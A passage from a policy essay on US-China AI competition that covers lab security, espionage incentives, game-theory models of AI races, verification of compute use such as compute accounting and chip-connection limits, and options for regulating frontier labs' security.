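The United States is probably moving from the first situation to the second. Labs are improving their protection of weights faster than their protection of conversations, which makes sense for each company. But well-protected weights and poorly protected conversations are the most alarming combination for Chinese leaders who think American superintelligence would leave them powerless. Better weight security may still be worth having, because it preserves time for safety work and keeps models away from criminals. Officials should expect it to increase China's interest in sabotage, though, and plan to offer some reassurance at the same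 time.

Leaving security gaps on purpose also might not reassure China. Beria suspected that accurate intelligence on the atomic bomb was a trap, and Chinese officers who found an American lab strangely easy to enter could suspect the same.

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, rejects the idea that vulnerability brings stability. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike. He concludes that the United States should hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it, while promising not to attack China's. His argument rests on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country gains total dominance.

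He also wants the US to know as much as possible about China's AI programmes. If both countries took his advice, each would try to watch the other while hiding its own projects. That could lead to the opaque race that Hendrycks and Khoja fear, unless the promises of restraint were credible.

### What models of AI races say about information

Researchers have used game theory to study how knowledge of a rival's progress affects the risks a country takes. The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams also have a level of enmity, e.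 At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, disaster is more likely on average when both capabilities are public. If neither team knows either capability, each does best by choosing a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both are public, the leader can choose a safety level only as high as its lead, because anything higher would let the other team win by cutting its own safety. The lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

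That average conceals a large difference between close races and lopsided ones.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster if neither team knows | Chance if both know |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 10% |

A leader can relax if it knows that it is far ahead, but not if it knows that its rival is close behind. If the lag is about three months, the current race looks more like the top row.

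The result depends on the assumption that teams start with fixed capabilities. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that the model ignores why teams invest in the race. The model also assumes that learning about a rival does not help a team copy or sabotage it, though real espionage can help with both.

In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied uncertainty in technology races between states. Abraham and colleagues cite their work as showing that changing who knows what can promote cooperation. But the new information has to be believable. If a state can exaggerate or hide its capabilities without anyone noticing, its rival learns very little from its announcements.

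In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose at the same time between normal and accelerated development of AGI, and exactly one of them gets it. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, both accelerate, even where both would be better off if neither did. If the risk outweighs the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model shows that two countries can race even when both understand their situation perfectly. It cannot show what spying would change, because it gives both countries the same information.

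Knowing whether a rival has stopped may matter more than knowing how far it has progressed. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies developing a technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. When the danger is high relative to the profits, each company would stop if and only if the others did. But if they cannot reliably tell whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that another will give up first.

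Certainty about the technology can also be harmful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race for superintelligence or accept a mutual pause. The states are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither side is sure that anyone can win. If a spy reported that an American lab had found a reliable path to superintelligence, China could therefore become less willing to pause. The result depends on how the states weigh the winner's advantage against the cost of a catastrophe, and a smaller advantage makes a pause easier to sustain.

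*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides similar evidence from an experiment with human players. People chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe choices brought faster progress. The researchers varied the maximum risk across three versions of the game. Players' choices depended more on their position in the race than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. Government leaders also hate to lose, although they have advisers and more time to think than the players did.

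These findings suggest that espionage tends to supply information that encourages racing rather than restraint. A spy can fairly easily report that a rival is ahead or that a new method works. Confirming that a rival has really stopped is much harder, because a source in one team may not know what another team is doing.

### Reassurance without spies

Verification could supply that kind of knowledge without exposing everything else. Under an agreement, each country would declare certain facts and let the other check them. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, which they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check it, for example by repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run, the inspectors can conclude that the site has not carried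 one out, without learning much about how the lab trains its models.

Scher and Thiergart's simplest method would limit the connections between groups of chips, which they think engineers could do with minor changes to existing technology. A group of 128 chips could communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with chips outside it. The group could still run a finished model and send out its text, but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run. Most of Scher and Thiergart's other technical methods need years of development, so inspectors would at first have to rely on visits, cameras, interviews and whistleblowers.

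Inspections also create a security risk, since an inspector may be a spy. But strong security and verification can support each other. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing weights from leaving a data centre and then monitoring the centre closely, which would work only if the weights stayed there. They also say that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if it could preserve its lead with export controls and very strong protection of weights. This is a reason to improve security, though it would not reassure China.

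A hotline is cheaper and faster than an inspection. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could help if a cyberattack or a runaway AI system looked like a deliberate act. It would be less useful for calming suspicions about a secret project. In the earlier example, one source's report raised a Chinese analyst's estimate that a US lab had automated its research to 31 per cent. American officials would probably deny the claim whether it was true or not. If they would deny it in 95 per cent of true cases and 99 per cent of false ones, a denial would lower the estimate only to 30 per cent. If inspectors would find signs of automation in 90 per cent of true cases and 10 per cent of false ones, an inspection that found none would lower the estimate from 31 to about 5 per cent.

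Mazarr proposes that the US and China start with formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects, together with more openness and cooperation on shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. He accepts that promises alone would not create enough trust. Weak US security could help, because if China is reading American officials' and executives' messages, it can see whether they mean what they promise in public.

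Hendrycks and Khoja think verification could eventually supplement espionage, but doubt that governments will hurry to build it unless sabotage is a real threat. Delaney recommends research on verification whatever one thinks of MAIM, because it keeps the option of an agreement open. This research is probably the least controversial step available to Washington. It costs little compared with an SL5 data centre, but it takes years, so it would have to start before a crisis.

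### What the US government has done

By late 2026, Washington had done more to pursue people and companies it accused of taking AI technology than to make labs protect it. It had prosecuted Linwei Ding, sanctioned his company and publicly accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation. Its work on the labs' defences was mostly advisory. In January, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information about securing AI agents, a task that overlaps only partly with keeping a lab's secrets. In July, NIST published its draft analysis of data-centre security.

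In May 2026, the America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* still urged federal policymakers to establish security standards for frontier model developers. The state laws in California and New York do not require developers to withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

### How other industries enforce security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined security rules in American industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. It found that effective systems need a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, independent checks and real penalties. Several of the systems studied had failed on at least one of these.

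Self-reporting was a common weakness. The Department of Defense let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The department now requires independent assessments for many contracts. Health-care regulators also relied on self-assessment at first, and found widespread violations when they began auditing. At one point, their office had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.

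Voluntary rules did not work well for the electricity grid either. An industry group had set reliability standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. In 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout, Congress gave the group power to penalise offenders. Rules can also lapse. The government can no longer enforce the security programme for high-risk chemical plants because the law behind it expired in 2023.

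Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI.

| Option | Source of pressure on labs | Expected security | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal security standards | A law, inspections and fines | High | High |
| Approval for government use | Access to federal contracts | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Reputation and peer pressure | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | The market | Low | Low |

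The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They interviewed few current lab employees and found little public data on which existing rules produce the best security. They do not recommend one option for every case, but say a government that expects catastrophic harm from AI has more reason to choose strict rules.

The first option looks strongest for defence against China because it is the only one that Mitch and colleagues expect to protect against states. It would also be easier to run for AI than for health care, because a regulator would inspect perhaps a dozen frontier developers instead of a million clinics and insurers, and could test each one thoroughly. The main difficulty is finding enough inspectors who understand both AI research and espionage, since the labs and intelligence agencies want to hire the same people.

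A regulator would also become a target, because it would hold the labs' security plans, reports of their weaknesses and perhaps background checks on their staff. According to Aschenbrenner, spies have stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. Congress could reduce the risk by having inspectors read the most sensitive documents at the labs without taking copies away.

Even a well-run regulator could not keep all news of a lab's progress from Chinese analysts, because the lab has to tell customers, investors and safety evaluators something about it.
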